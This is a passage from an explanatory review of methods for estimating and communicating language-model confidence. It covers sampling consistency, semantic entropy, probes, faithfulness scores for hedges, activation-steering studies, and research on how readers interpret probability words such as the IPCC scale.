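The usual problem is that models rate their own answers too highly, as in the first section's multiple-choice example, where the confidences added up to far more than 100%. With GPT-3.5, P(True) was worse calibrated than agreement among ten samples on all three of Tian and colleagues' datasets. P(True) can also work well on one dataset and fail on a similar one. In *Think Twice Before Trusting*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 judge whether reviews were positive or negative. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.80 on film reviews but 0.55, barely above guessing, on product reviews.

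Token probabilities can also refine a written number. A model that writes "0.9" may have come close to writing "0.8". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that averages the values of the ten digits that could follow "0.", weighted by their probabilities, counting 9 as 0.95, 8 as 0.85 and so on. If 9 has a probability of 0.6, 8 has 0.3 and 5 has 0.1, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.88. This requires no extra calls to the model, and it breaks up the clusters that form when a model keeps writing the same few numbers.

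### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

Self-consistency is the share of sampled answers that agree with the one the user will see. Like the faithfulness score in the previous section, which counts contradictions, it relies on asking the same question repeatedly. It needs only the model's text output, but the sampling must involve some randomness, because a model that always chooses the most probable token will give nearly the same answer each time and look certain.

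Suppose we ask ten times which risk rises when someone takes ibuprofen with sertraline, and get these answers:

| Meaning | Wording | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding in the digestive tract | "stomach bleeding" (3), "bleeding in the gut" (2), "gastrointestinal haemorrhage" (2) | 7 |
| Serotonin syndrome | "serotonin syndrome" (2) | 2 |
| Kidney damage | "kidney damage" (1) | 1 |

Suppose a model answers the same question ten times. The most common answer, "stomach bleeding", appears only three times, so a program that compares the wording reports a confidence of 0.3. But seven of the answers mean the same thing, so the confidence should be 0.7. To group answers by meaning, one can ask a second model whether each answer in a pair implies the other, and put the two in the same group only if both do.

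Kuhn and colleagues introduced **semantic entropy**, which measures how spread out a model's sampled answers are across different meanings. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to compute it by sampling answers, grouping them by meaning, adding up the probability in each group, and calculating the entropy across the groups.

semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) × log p(group)

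The full version calculates each answer's probability from the probabilities of its tokens. If we have only the text, we can use the shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 0.36 + 0.46 + 0.33 = 1.16 bits (the terms are rounded). It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 3.32 bits if they all had different meanings. Without grouping by meaning, the five wordings in the table would give 2.25 bits, which makes the model look much less certain than it is.

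Semantic entropy measures the spread of the model's answers to a question, so it is 1.16 bits whichever answer the user sees. Self-consistency gives a confidence for a particular answer, so if the chatbot happened to reply "kidney damage", its confidence would be 0.1. Entropy can rank questions by how doubtful their answers are, but it isn't a probability, and turning 1.16 bits into "70% sure" requires questions with known answers.

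Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. If seven of ten agree, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share that would agree over many more samples runs from about 40% to 89%. More samples narrow the interval, but each one costs as much as a full answer. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) put the price of ten samples from Gemini 3.1 Pro on a medical test at about 2 cents per question, using May 2026 prices. At that rate, a million questions would cost about $20,000. Combining four samples with the model's stated confidence and other signals cost about 1.1 cents per question.

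The best-known failure is the self-consistent error, where all ten samples repeat the same mistake. The second model can also group answers wrongly, for instance by treating "stomach bleeding" and "bleeding in the gut" as different claims. For some requests, varied answers are not a sign of a problem. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always tells the same joke, which would be perfectly consistent but not very useful.

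### Training a probe

The last method, training a probe, needs the most access to the model. A developer runs the model on questions with known answers, records its activations for each one and marks each answer right or wrong. She then trains the probe to predict the mark from the activations and tests it on questions not used in training. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation to each answer, because the model computes the activations anyway.

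*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 for probes on the activations of small models whose stated confidence was close to chance on the same questions. Someone with access to the activations usually has the token probabilities too. These are worth trying first because the paper reports that their entropy, computed in a single pass, also separated right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence did.

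Probes typically fail on unfamiliar questions, as Tan and colleagues' did. A probe also works only for the model it was trained on, so updating the model means collecting new activations and retraining the probe.

### Getting more from a prompt

Besides taking more samples, developers who can see only a model's text can have it consider alternative answers before it gives its confidence. Li and colleagues propose this because, they argue, a model that evaluates only its own answer tends to approve it. For the question about ibuprofen and sertraline, a developer using their method would ask the model for the best case that the drugs interact and then for the best case that they don't. In a further prompt, the developer would give the model both cases and ask for the possible answers with a probability for each. Because the order of the cases affects the result, the method shuffles them and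 averages the scores.

Having GPT-3.5 make a case for each option gave an AUROC of 0.84 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, compared with 0.69 for asking directly for several guesses and 0.71 for self-consistency. The extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. When Li and colleagues replaced these cases with several of the model's own lines of reasoning towards an answer, the AUROC fell to 0.79 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.70 to 0.54 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

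The advantage didn't hold on CommonsenseQA with another model, GLM-4, where the method reached 0.73 and simply sampling answers with step-by-step reasoning reached 0.83. The method also requires a list of candidate answers. A multiple-choice test supplies one, but for an open question the developer has to find or generate the candidates, and can easily leave out the right one.

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, instead give the model a record of its past overconfidence. The model first plays 50 rounds of a game in which it answers a multiple-choice question, states its confidence and receives a score. With k options and a stated confidence of c, the scores are:

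- right answer: 30 × log₂(kc)
- wrong answer: 30 × log₂(k(1 − c)/(k − 1))

With four options, stating 25%, the chance of guessing correctly, scores 0 whether the answer is right or wrong. Stating 90% scores +55 if the answer is right and −87 if it is wrong, while stating 99% scores +60 or −187. Going from 90% to 99% thus gains about 5 points if the answer is right and loses 100 if it is wrong, which raises the expected score only if the answer is at least 96% likely to be right. This is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best expected score by stating its actual confidence. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% scores about 12 points on average, while stating 90% loses about 2.

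Afterwards, the developer puts a transcript of the game before every new question and asks the model to think step by step. The transcript includes each score and a running verdict such as "overconfident". The model's weights don't change. Fang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B, gpt-oss-20B and o3-mini with academic, trivia and arithmetic questions. On average, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.311 to 0.130.

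Most of that improvement came from step-by-step reasoning, which alone brought the ECE down to 0.166, while the game alone brought it down only to 0.279. Reasoning also raised the average accuracy from 64% to 78%, which lowers the ECE of an overconfident model even if its stated confidence stays the same. For o3-mini, the full method reduced the ECE only from 0.101 to 0.087, and the AUROC fell from 0.720 to 0.684. The game therefore seems most useful for weaker, badly overconfident models. Fang and colleagues describe their method as needing no labelled calibration set, but the game needs 50 questions with known answers, which can come from a public test, as theirs did. The transcript also makes every later prompt longer.

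### Comparing the methods

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares three of the methods on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with 50 questions per test. On GPQA, which consists of hard science questions, self-consistency had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31), followed by stated confidence (0.21) and P(True) (0.19). But stated confidence had the lowest average error rate as one accepts less and less confident answers (0.30, against 0.44 for self-consistency). With only 50 questions, none of these differences is reliable. The stated confidence was also an average of ten ratings, so it took no less computation than sampling.

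On AIME, a mathematics competition, the model got hardly any questions right and all three signals were weak. The program could extract a written confidence for only three of the 50 questions, and those ratings were all close to 0.92. Such formatting failures are easy to overlook, and an evaluation that drops the unreadable replies may produce results that are too favourable.

Fang and colleagues' results also suggest that no method is best for every model. Besides their own method, they tested a plain written number, agreement among five samples and a version of P(True). Of these three, the version of P(True) had the highest AUROC on gpt-oss-20B, at 0.78, followed by agreement at 0.74 and the number at 0.72. On o3-mini, agreement was highest at 0.74, and the other two reached 0.72. These models are smaller or older than today's leading ones, so the ranking may well change again.

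The elaborate methods also may not be worth the extra computation. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* states that semantic entropy detects hallucinations better than raw token probabilities. But Yang, Han and colleagues, who reviewed the literature up to May 2025, considered it unclear whether any advanced method reliably beats a simple entropy score computed from token probabilities. They note that some methods multiply the computation needed for an answer by 2 to 20 or more. The simple score is therefore worth including as a baseline whenever token probabilities are available.

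Combining signals looks more promising than choosing the single best one. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common method, in which the developer asks the model for its confidence with each sample and averages it over the samples that gave the majority answer. Suppose seven of our ten samples say "bleeding" with an average stated confidence of 90%. The developer then has 70% agreement and 90% stated confidence, and can use questions with known answers to decide how much weight to give each.

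### Choosing a method

| Available access | Budget per question | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | One reply | Ask for a probability in the same reply, with several guesses if the model is large |
| Text only | Four to ten replies | Group the answers by meaning, and ask for a probability with each |
| Text only, with a short list of possible answers | A few calls per option | Have the model argue for each option before it assigns probabilities |
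| Token probabilities | One reply, or one short extra call | Compute the entropy of the answer's tokens, then try P(True) |
| Activations, and many questions with known answers | Almost nothing after training | Train a probe, and test it on a topic it hasn't seen |

A sensible first step is to ask the model a few hundred questions typical of its users, have it state a percentage confidence in each answer, and grade the answers. If wrong answers tend to get lower numbers, the developer can rescale the numbers and needs no other method. If nearly every answer gets 95% or more, rescaling won't help much, and the money is better spent on sampling several answers to each question. A hospital could use both methods, with a single reply for questions about opening hours and ten samples for questions about drug interactions.

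## Checking whether the hedges track anything inside the model

The second chatbot said it wasn't sure about ibuprofen and sertraline and advised the woman to ask a pharmacist. This hedge fits its internal confidence of 0.55. But health websites often give this advice, and a model that had learned to copy their style might write the same words about two drugs even when all its sampled answers agreed. One reply therefore can't show whether the hedge came from the model's uncertainty or from a copied style.

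To check whether a model's hedges track anything inside it, researchers can compare the hedges with the model's repeated answers across many questions, or they can change its activations and see whether its stated confidence changes too.

### Scoring hedges against repeated answers

In 2024, Yona and colleagues proposed a faithfulness score equal to 1 minus the gap between an answer's decisiveness and the model's internal confidence in it. They used Gemini Ultra, a Google model, to judge both. For decisiveness, it read the question and answer and estimated how probable a reader would find the claim from the wording alone. For internal confidence, it checked which of 20 further answers contradicted the claim.

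The judge's confidence scores, the second measurement, closely matched scores based on the researchers' own labels, with a correlation of 0.97 on 100 answers. The decisiveness scores are less reliable. They broadly agreed with a survey of how people read common hedges, but when Liu, Yona and colleagues tried the same set-up on 300 hedged answers in *MetaFaith* (2025), they found a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings. A different judge and prompt raised the correlation to 0.67.

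A plain average of the faithfulness scores would flatter models that are usually sure. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1, so the faithfulness of each answer equals the internal confidence. Suppose such a model has an internal confidence of 0.95 in 90 of its answers and 0.35 in another 10. It averages 0.89 without hedging a single shaky answer. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bins by internal confidence, average the faithfulness in each bin, and give every bin the same weight. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG:

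cMFG = (sum of the ten bins' average faithfulness) / 10

A model that never hedges now scores about 0.05 in the lowest bin, 0.95 in the highest and 0.5 overall. In their 2026 position paper, Yona and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose decisiveness is independent of its confidence. They report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

The 0.5 baseline is right for a model that never hedges, but too low for one that always hedges. If every answer has a decisiveness of d, and all ten bins contain answers, then

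cMFG ≈ 1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) / 2

This gives 0.5 for d = 1, 0.66 for d = 0.8 and 0.75 for d = 0.5. A model that put "maybe" before every answer could therefore beat the leading models, even though its hedges wouldn't distinguish uncertain answers from the rest. One can check for this by shuffling a model's hedges among its answers and recomputing the score. If the score barely falls, the hedges weren't tracking individual answers. Another way to check is to measure the correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence.

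Yona and colleagues tested five Gemini and GPT models from 2023 and 2024 on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things, and on Natural Questions, which comes from real user queries. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt asked for hedges where appropriate, Gemini Ultra's score on PopQA rose to 0.70. Adding four worked examples lowered it to 0.53 but raised GPT-4's score from 0.58 to 0.63. Even in the best cases, decisiveness and internal confidence were only weakly correlated. The models hedged some answers that they repeated consistently and didn't hedge some that varied.

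### What MetaFaith's prompts gained

Liu and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 16 models and 1,000 questions from each of 10 datasets, on subjects including science, mathematics and common sense. When the models were not asked to express uncertainty, their average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of several simple prompts for each dataset, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. No prompt wording was consistently best.

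The correlations were again weak when Liu and colleagues compared each model's average decisiveness with its average internal confidence across datasets. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation lay between −0.22 and 0.23. Most models did not become noticeably less decisive on the datasets where their answers varied more.

Some methods for matching confidence to accuracy made faithfulness worse. One of them, Fact-and-Reflection, has the model list relevant facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence. In tests of four models on four datasets, it lowered cMFG from a range of 0.51–0.62 to a range of 0.17–0.29.

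MetaFaith is a method for writing better prompts. A second model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes a standing instruction based on ideas about metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Some versions instruct the model being tested to reflect on its confidence before answering. Others describe it as very good at sensing its own uncertainty, with or without examples of hedges. The version with examples worked best. Averaged over the datasets, it raised cMFG by as much as 0.24 compared with a simple request for hedges, with little change in accuracy. Human judges preferred the replies it produced to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

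The talk of metacognition accounts for only part of the gain. Liu and colleagues removed it from the instructions and kept the examples of hedges, with these results on PopQA:

| Model | Simple request | Hedge examples only | Full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
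| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The examples alone produced between half and three quarters of the improvement. They may help a model choose a suitable hedge, or they may just make it hedge more. A model could also get the best score in the table, 0.75, by hedging every answer to the same moderate degree. GPT-4o mini may not have done this, but cMFG alone can't rule it out. Ruling it out requires checking whether the model's hedges vary with its internal confidence.

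### Thirteen models' private dictionaries

A model could also use hedges consistently but not as people do. If it wrote "perhaps" only when its answers were very stable, it would score badly on cMFG, but a reader who knew this pattern could still tell from the word that an answer was stable. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use hedges with consistent meanings of their own, using 13 models and 11 datasets.

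They asked each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when it was uncertain. For every hedge that appeared at least ten times, they averaged the model's internal confidence, again estimated from repeated answers, over the sentences containing that hedge. This average is the hedge's marker internal confidence, and it doesn't depend on how people interpret the hedge. If "I think" appeared in sentences with internal confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its value would be 0.7. Sentences without a hedge formed their own category.

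| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, another dataset | Spread between hedges | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
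| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

The two error columns show how far a hedge's value is from the internal confidence of new sentences that contain it. For GPT-5, a dictionary compiled on one dataset was off by 0.11 on average for new questions from the same dataset, but by 0.26 for questions from another. Someone who knew that GPT-5's "likely" stood for 0.80 on trivia could easily be wrong by a quarter of the scale on a different subject. Every model had a larger error on questions from another dataset, though for Qwen3-32B it rose only from 0.11 to 0.13.

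The spread column shows how far apart a model's hedges are. It is the standard deviation of the hedges' values divided by their mean, averaged over the datasets, and it runs from 0.08 to 0.29. (The paper's text gives the lower end as 0.17, but three models in its table fall below that.) If the values average 0.70, a spread of 0.08 means a standard deviation of about 0.06, so most of the hedges have nearly the same value. Internal confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each dataset, so a shortage of uncertain answers doesn't explain the narrow spread. A narrow spread can also make the errors look good. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest errors in the table, but its hedges hardly differ in value, and their order changes a good deal from one dataset to the next.

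For most models, the ranking of hedges seems stable across datasets only when unhedged sentences are included. Without them, Qwen3-32B's rank correlation drops from 0.88 to 0.27, so "probably" may not reliably outrank "perhaps" from one dataset to another. Gemini 2.5 Flash drops from 0.86 to 0.39 and Llama 3.1-8B from 0.46 to 0.18, while Qwen3-1.7B barely changes, from 0.77 to 0.78.

A small example shows how one category can have such an effect. If three hedges are ranked in random order on each dataset, their rank correlation averages 0. If unhedged sentences are added as a fourth category that ranks first on both datasets, the average rises to 0.6, although the order of the hedges is still random. For most of the models whose results Liu and Cohan report this way, the presence of a hedge therefore seems more informative than the choice of hedge.

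The values also vary with the difficulty of the dataset. For seven of the 13 models, the correlation between a hedge's value and the model's accuracy on the dataset was above 0.6. The same "I think" goes with stable answers on an easy dataset and unstable ones on a hard dataset, as one would expect if the model used the phrase partly out of habit. Within a family, larger models tended to have steadier values for each hedge, but the values of different hedges were usually no further apart. Liu and Cohan's plots did show several distinct clusters of values for some larger models, so these models may express a few coarse levels of uncertainty, with many synonyms for each.

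Liu and Cohan then gave four models a MetaFaith-style instruction. The spread between hedges fell in all four, for example from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1-8B. This strengthens the suspicion that such prompts raise cMFG partly by making models hedge more in general, but it doesn't prove it, because most of these models were not in the MetaFaith experiments. A developer who uses such a prompt should measure the spread as well as cMFG.

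### Turning the hedging up and down

Even if hedges correlated strongly with consistency, the model might only be copying them from its training texts. Models give inconsistent answers to questions about obscure people, and training texts often say "may have been" about the same subjects. A model that hedged by topic would therefore hedge in many of the right places without using any internal estimate of its confidence. Researchers have to intervene on the model to learn what produces the hedges.

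In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in a model's activations that controls how doubtful its text sounds. (A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers that make up an activation.) They collected the questions that a model answered most and least doubtfully, recorded the activations at the last token of each question, and subtracted the least doubtful group's average from the most doubtful group's. Adding this difference while the model wrote made its answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made them more decisive. A direction found on TriviaQA also worked on two other datasets. The pattern held in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, although Qwen was less sensitive.

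So the experiment shows that the direction helps cause the hedging, but not that it represents the model's confidence in its answer. It may mainly control how doubtful the answer sounds. For Llama 3.1-8B, the correlation between how doubtful the answers sounded and their semantic entropy was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on Natural Questions and only 0.05 on PopQA. Ji and colleagues also found the direction at the end of the question, before the model had written any answer to evaluate.

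They used the control to make the wording match the entropy more closely. When a detector flagged a likely hallucination, they shifted the activations towards more uncertain wording, in proportion to the gap between the wording and the entropy. Averaged over the three datasets, this reduced Llama 3.1-8B's confident wrong answers from 32.4% to 22.3% of all questions. About two thirds of the reduction came from the model declining to answer, and the rest from wrong answers that were now hedged. Refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, and right answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%.

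Pushing the activations in a random direction also reduced confident wrong answers, so the doubt direction can't be credited with the whole improvement. On Natural Questions, they fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with the random direction and to 26.2% with the doubt direction. On TriviaQA, the random direction achieved most of the effect, reducing them from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the doubt direction.

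### Hedges, abstention and numbers

A model might use different internal mechanisms to write "might", to say "I don't know" and to state its confidence as a number. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) compared all three in Qwen3-4B, using short stories in which logic settles whether doubt is warranted. For example, a pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil is in the blue box, but if it rules out only white, the pencil might be in the blue box. This design avoids having to estimate internal confidence from samples, though it tests doubt about incomplete evidence in the prompt, not about facts the model recalls imperfectly.

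When the story left the answer open, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases with hedges, 27% with abstention and 80% with scores from 1 to 5. When it used scores, it nearly always gave a 5.

Mazzaccara and colleagues then broke the activations down into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to something specific. They selected 20 features that were active in uncertain stories and pushed the model towards words like "might". Boosting these features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident answers in the hedging format. Suppressing them on stories the model had handled correctly reduced its expressions of uncertainty from 99% to 0%. Boosting or suppressing random features had no effect, and suppressing the corresponding features for certainty didn't make the model less certain. The researchers conclude that Qwen3-4B is certain by default and expresses doubt only when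 this small group of features overrides the default.

The same features had less influence on the other two formats. Boosting them turned 30 of 82 overconfident answers into "I don't know", but corrected only 1 of 241 overconfident scores. The boost was too weak to change those scores because the model already gave the token "5" an average probability of 0.95. The intervention shows that the three formats only partly share a signal of doubt, which a correlation across stories might have missed. A developer who fixes a model's hedges therefore can't assume that its numerical confidence ratings have improved. These results come from one small model answering without step-by-step reasoning, and larger models may differ.

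### Where a confidence rating comes from

The most detailed evidence concerns the confidence ratings a model gives on request. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked whether a model works out its confidence only when asked, or already does so while processing its answer. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model.

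Kumaran and colleagues used prompts that contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and, later, a colon after which the model wrote its rating. Such a model can use only earlier text when it processes a token, so what it computes at the line break can't depend on the later request for a rating. They intervened at the line break in several ways.

- **Steering.** They added a high-confidence or low-confidence direction at the line break, and the rating rose or fell. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the network. At the colon, it peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering the token just after the line break did nothing.
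- **Restoring.** They erased the information in the answer by replacing its tokens' activations with averages, and the rating collapsed to the lowest level. Putting back the original activation at the line break alone recovered part of it.
- **Swapping.** They moved the line-break activation from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The rating fell, although the question and answer on the page stayed the same. Swaps between two questions with similar ratings had no such effect, so the activation carried something about confidence and not just about the other answer.
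- **Blocking.** With a shorter prompt, they prevented the colon from drawing on particular tokens. Cutting it off from the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Cutting it off from the line break changed about 21%.

Together these results suggest that the model evaluates its answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result at the line break, and retrieves it when the prompt asks for a rating. The interventions only partly restored or disrupted the ratings, so other routes probably contribute. With the original, longer prompt, cutting the colon off from the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also passed through the tokens between them.

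The stored evaluation reflects more than the probability of the answer's wording. Six measures based on token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the activation at the line break explained 38%. Steering the token from which the model produces its answer had no effect on the rating. However, the ratings were slightly worse than average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

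Kumaran and colleagues could also use probes to predict both correctness and stated confidence from activations at several places where steering had no effect. An accurate probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it there, so the probe is poor evidence that the model's hedges express that information.

The swap is close to a test of introspection, in the limited sense that a report should change when the state behind it changes, even if the visible text doesn't. Gemma's ratings partly met this standard. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether this is introspection in any stronger sense. Their experiments also asked the model to rate short answers, so they don't show that a spontaneous "I think" draws on the same stored evaluation.

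Even if a model evaluates its answer, something may still inflate the confidence score it writes. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced this inflation in two models with 3 billion parameters. They took wrong answers that a model had rated highly and replaced each with the right answer, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. They then selected the cases where confidence fell, meaning the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one, and traced which parts of the network caused the difference. Removing 3,000 connections out of more than half a million eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones.

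Adjusting ten components while the model gave its rating greatly improved calibration. On PopQA, the expected calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama-3.2-3B. These components do inflate the ratings, but lowering the ratings doesn't necessarily make them more informative about which answers are right. When Zhao and colleagues increased the adjustment for Llama from 0.5 to 0.6, the calibration error dropped from 0.063 to 0.020, but the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were the same in both cases, so the stronger adjustment probably made the ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

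### Consistency is only a stand-in

The main limit on the behavioural tests is that sampling consistency is only a proxy for internal confidence. The same samples can give different consistency scores depending on how the judge compares them. Yona and colleagues counted only contradictions, whereas Liu and colleagues asked whether each sample supported the claim and counted unclear cases as half. Other measures of internal confidence that Liu and colleagues tried in early experiments agreed poorly with the models' wording. A hedge can therefore look more or less faithful depending on the measure.

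Consistency can also be misleading in individual cases. Ji and colleagues found that when a model declined to answer in every sample, its semantic entropy was low, as if it were certain, because the samples all had the same meaning. A model can also give the same right answer every time but add different details, which raises the entropy and makes the model look unsure.

Kumaran and colleagues' results make low faithfulness scores harder to interpret. If a model's rating expresses a stored evaluation of one particular answer, the rating may match that evaluation and still disagree with the spread of answers the model would give on other attempts. A low score would then show that two internal measures differ, not that the model had copied a style.

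A stricter test would change how strongly a model favours one answer over another, leave the text and the mechanism that produces hedges unchanged, and check whether the hedges change accordingly. None of these interventions quite does that. Ji and colleagues changed how readily a model expresses doubt, as did Mazzaccara and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues changed how highly a model rates itself, and Kumaran and colleagues changed the evaluation that the rating comes from.

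## Choosing words that readers will understand as intended

Suppose a chatbot has an internal confidence of 0.7 in an answer, and its developer has checked that such answers are right 70% of the time. The reply still has to convey that 70% to the reader. If the developer chooses "likely" and the reader takes it to mean 50%, the hedge has failed, however well it tracks the model's confidence. Intelligence analysts and psychologists were working on this problem decades before chatbots existed.

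### Kent's five phrases

In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent (1964), who worked on such estimates at the CIA, recalls telling a senior State Department official that he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

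Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meanings. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions. Their second attempt started from the odds and had five levels:

- almost certain: 93%, give or take 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take 5

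They kept "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled out modifiers such as "serious".

Some colleagues, whom Kent nicknamed the poets, objected that the definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers would take in only the general meaning, however carefully the analyst chose the word. Kent admitted this. A later CIA introduction to his essay notes that his efforts to quantify such judgments did not prevail. A survey in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

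### How widely readers differ

Psychologists later measured the disagreement. Wallsten and colleagues showed in 1986 that a single probability word is compatible with a wide range of numbers. How people read the word also depends on the subject. Windschitl (2003) points out that people might read "likely" differently in a forecast of snow for Minnesota than in one for Missouri, where snowstorms are rarer.

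The probabilities people assign to opposite phrases don't always add up to 100%. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) cites a 1967 experiment in which people put "quite likely" at 79% on average and "quite unlikely" at 11%, a total of 90%. "Impossible" has a stable meaning of around 3%, but "possible" means different things to different groups, and some people accept it for almost any percentage. In YouGov's *How likely is likely?*, half of the respondents called an event with a 50% chance "likely" and 17% called it "unlikely".

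People don't usually notice these differences. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) describe an illusion of communication, in which people assume that everyone reads the words as they do.

Numbers would avoid much of this, and many researchers have urged doctors to use them. But studies by Brun and Teigen, Erev and Cohen, and Wallsten and colleagues found that people on average prefer to give probabilities in words and to receive them in numbers. Beyth-Marom (1982) suggested that one motive for using words is that they make a forecast harder to prove wrong. A chatbot is always the one giving the probability, so it should follow the reader's preference. But Budescu and Wallsten (1995) warn that the standard advice on communicating probabilities isn't right in every case and often conflicts with what people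 want.

### Testing the climate panel's scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published the kind of scale Kent had wanted, for use in its reports. Budescu and colleagues tested it on 223 people from a university community in Illinois. Each person read 13 sentences based on the 2007 report and estimated the probability that its authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each phrase, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one.

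| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Median reading without ranges | Median reading with ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers interpreted the phrases as closer to 50% than intended. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. When the phrases appeared without numerical ranges, readers' median estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" were the same, perhaps partly because several of those sentences contained a second negative ("very unlikely that heat waves will not continue").

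The table of definitions helped only a little. People who could open it put the phrases in the wrong order about as often as those who couldn't (1.7 reversals per person against 1.8). Putting ranges in the sentence worked better, and cut the share of estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%. That share is still high, considering that all or part of the definition was printed next to the phrase.

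Budescu later repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that one group saw the translated phrases alone and the other saw them with the numbers in brackets. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people who saw the phrases alone interpreted them as the IPCC intended, compared with 40% of those who also saw the numbers. The numbers also made interpretations more similar across languages.

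This suggests that a number in the reply itself would help a chatbot's users more than a glossary on a help page, which would probably help them little.

### Turning phrases into numbers

Researchers need a table that matches phrases to probabilities, both to choose a hedge for a given confidence and to score the hedges a model writes. The simplest way to make one is to survey people and average their answers. The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words Dataset* records what people understood by sentences such as "chances are slight it will rain tomorrow". It covers only 18 phrases and just over a hundred people, yet Yona and colleagues used it to check their decisiveness scores.

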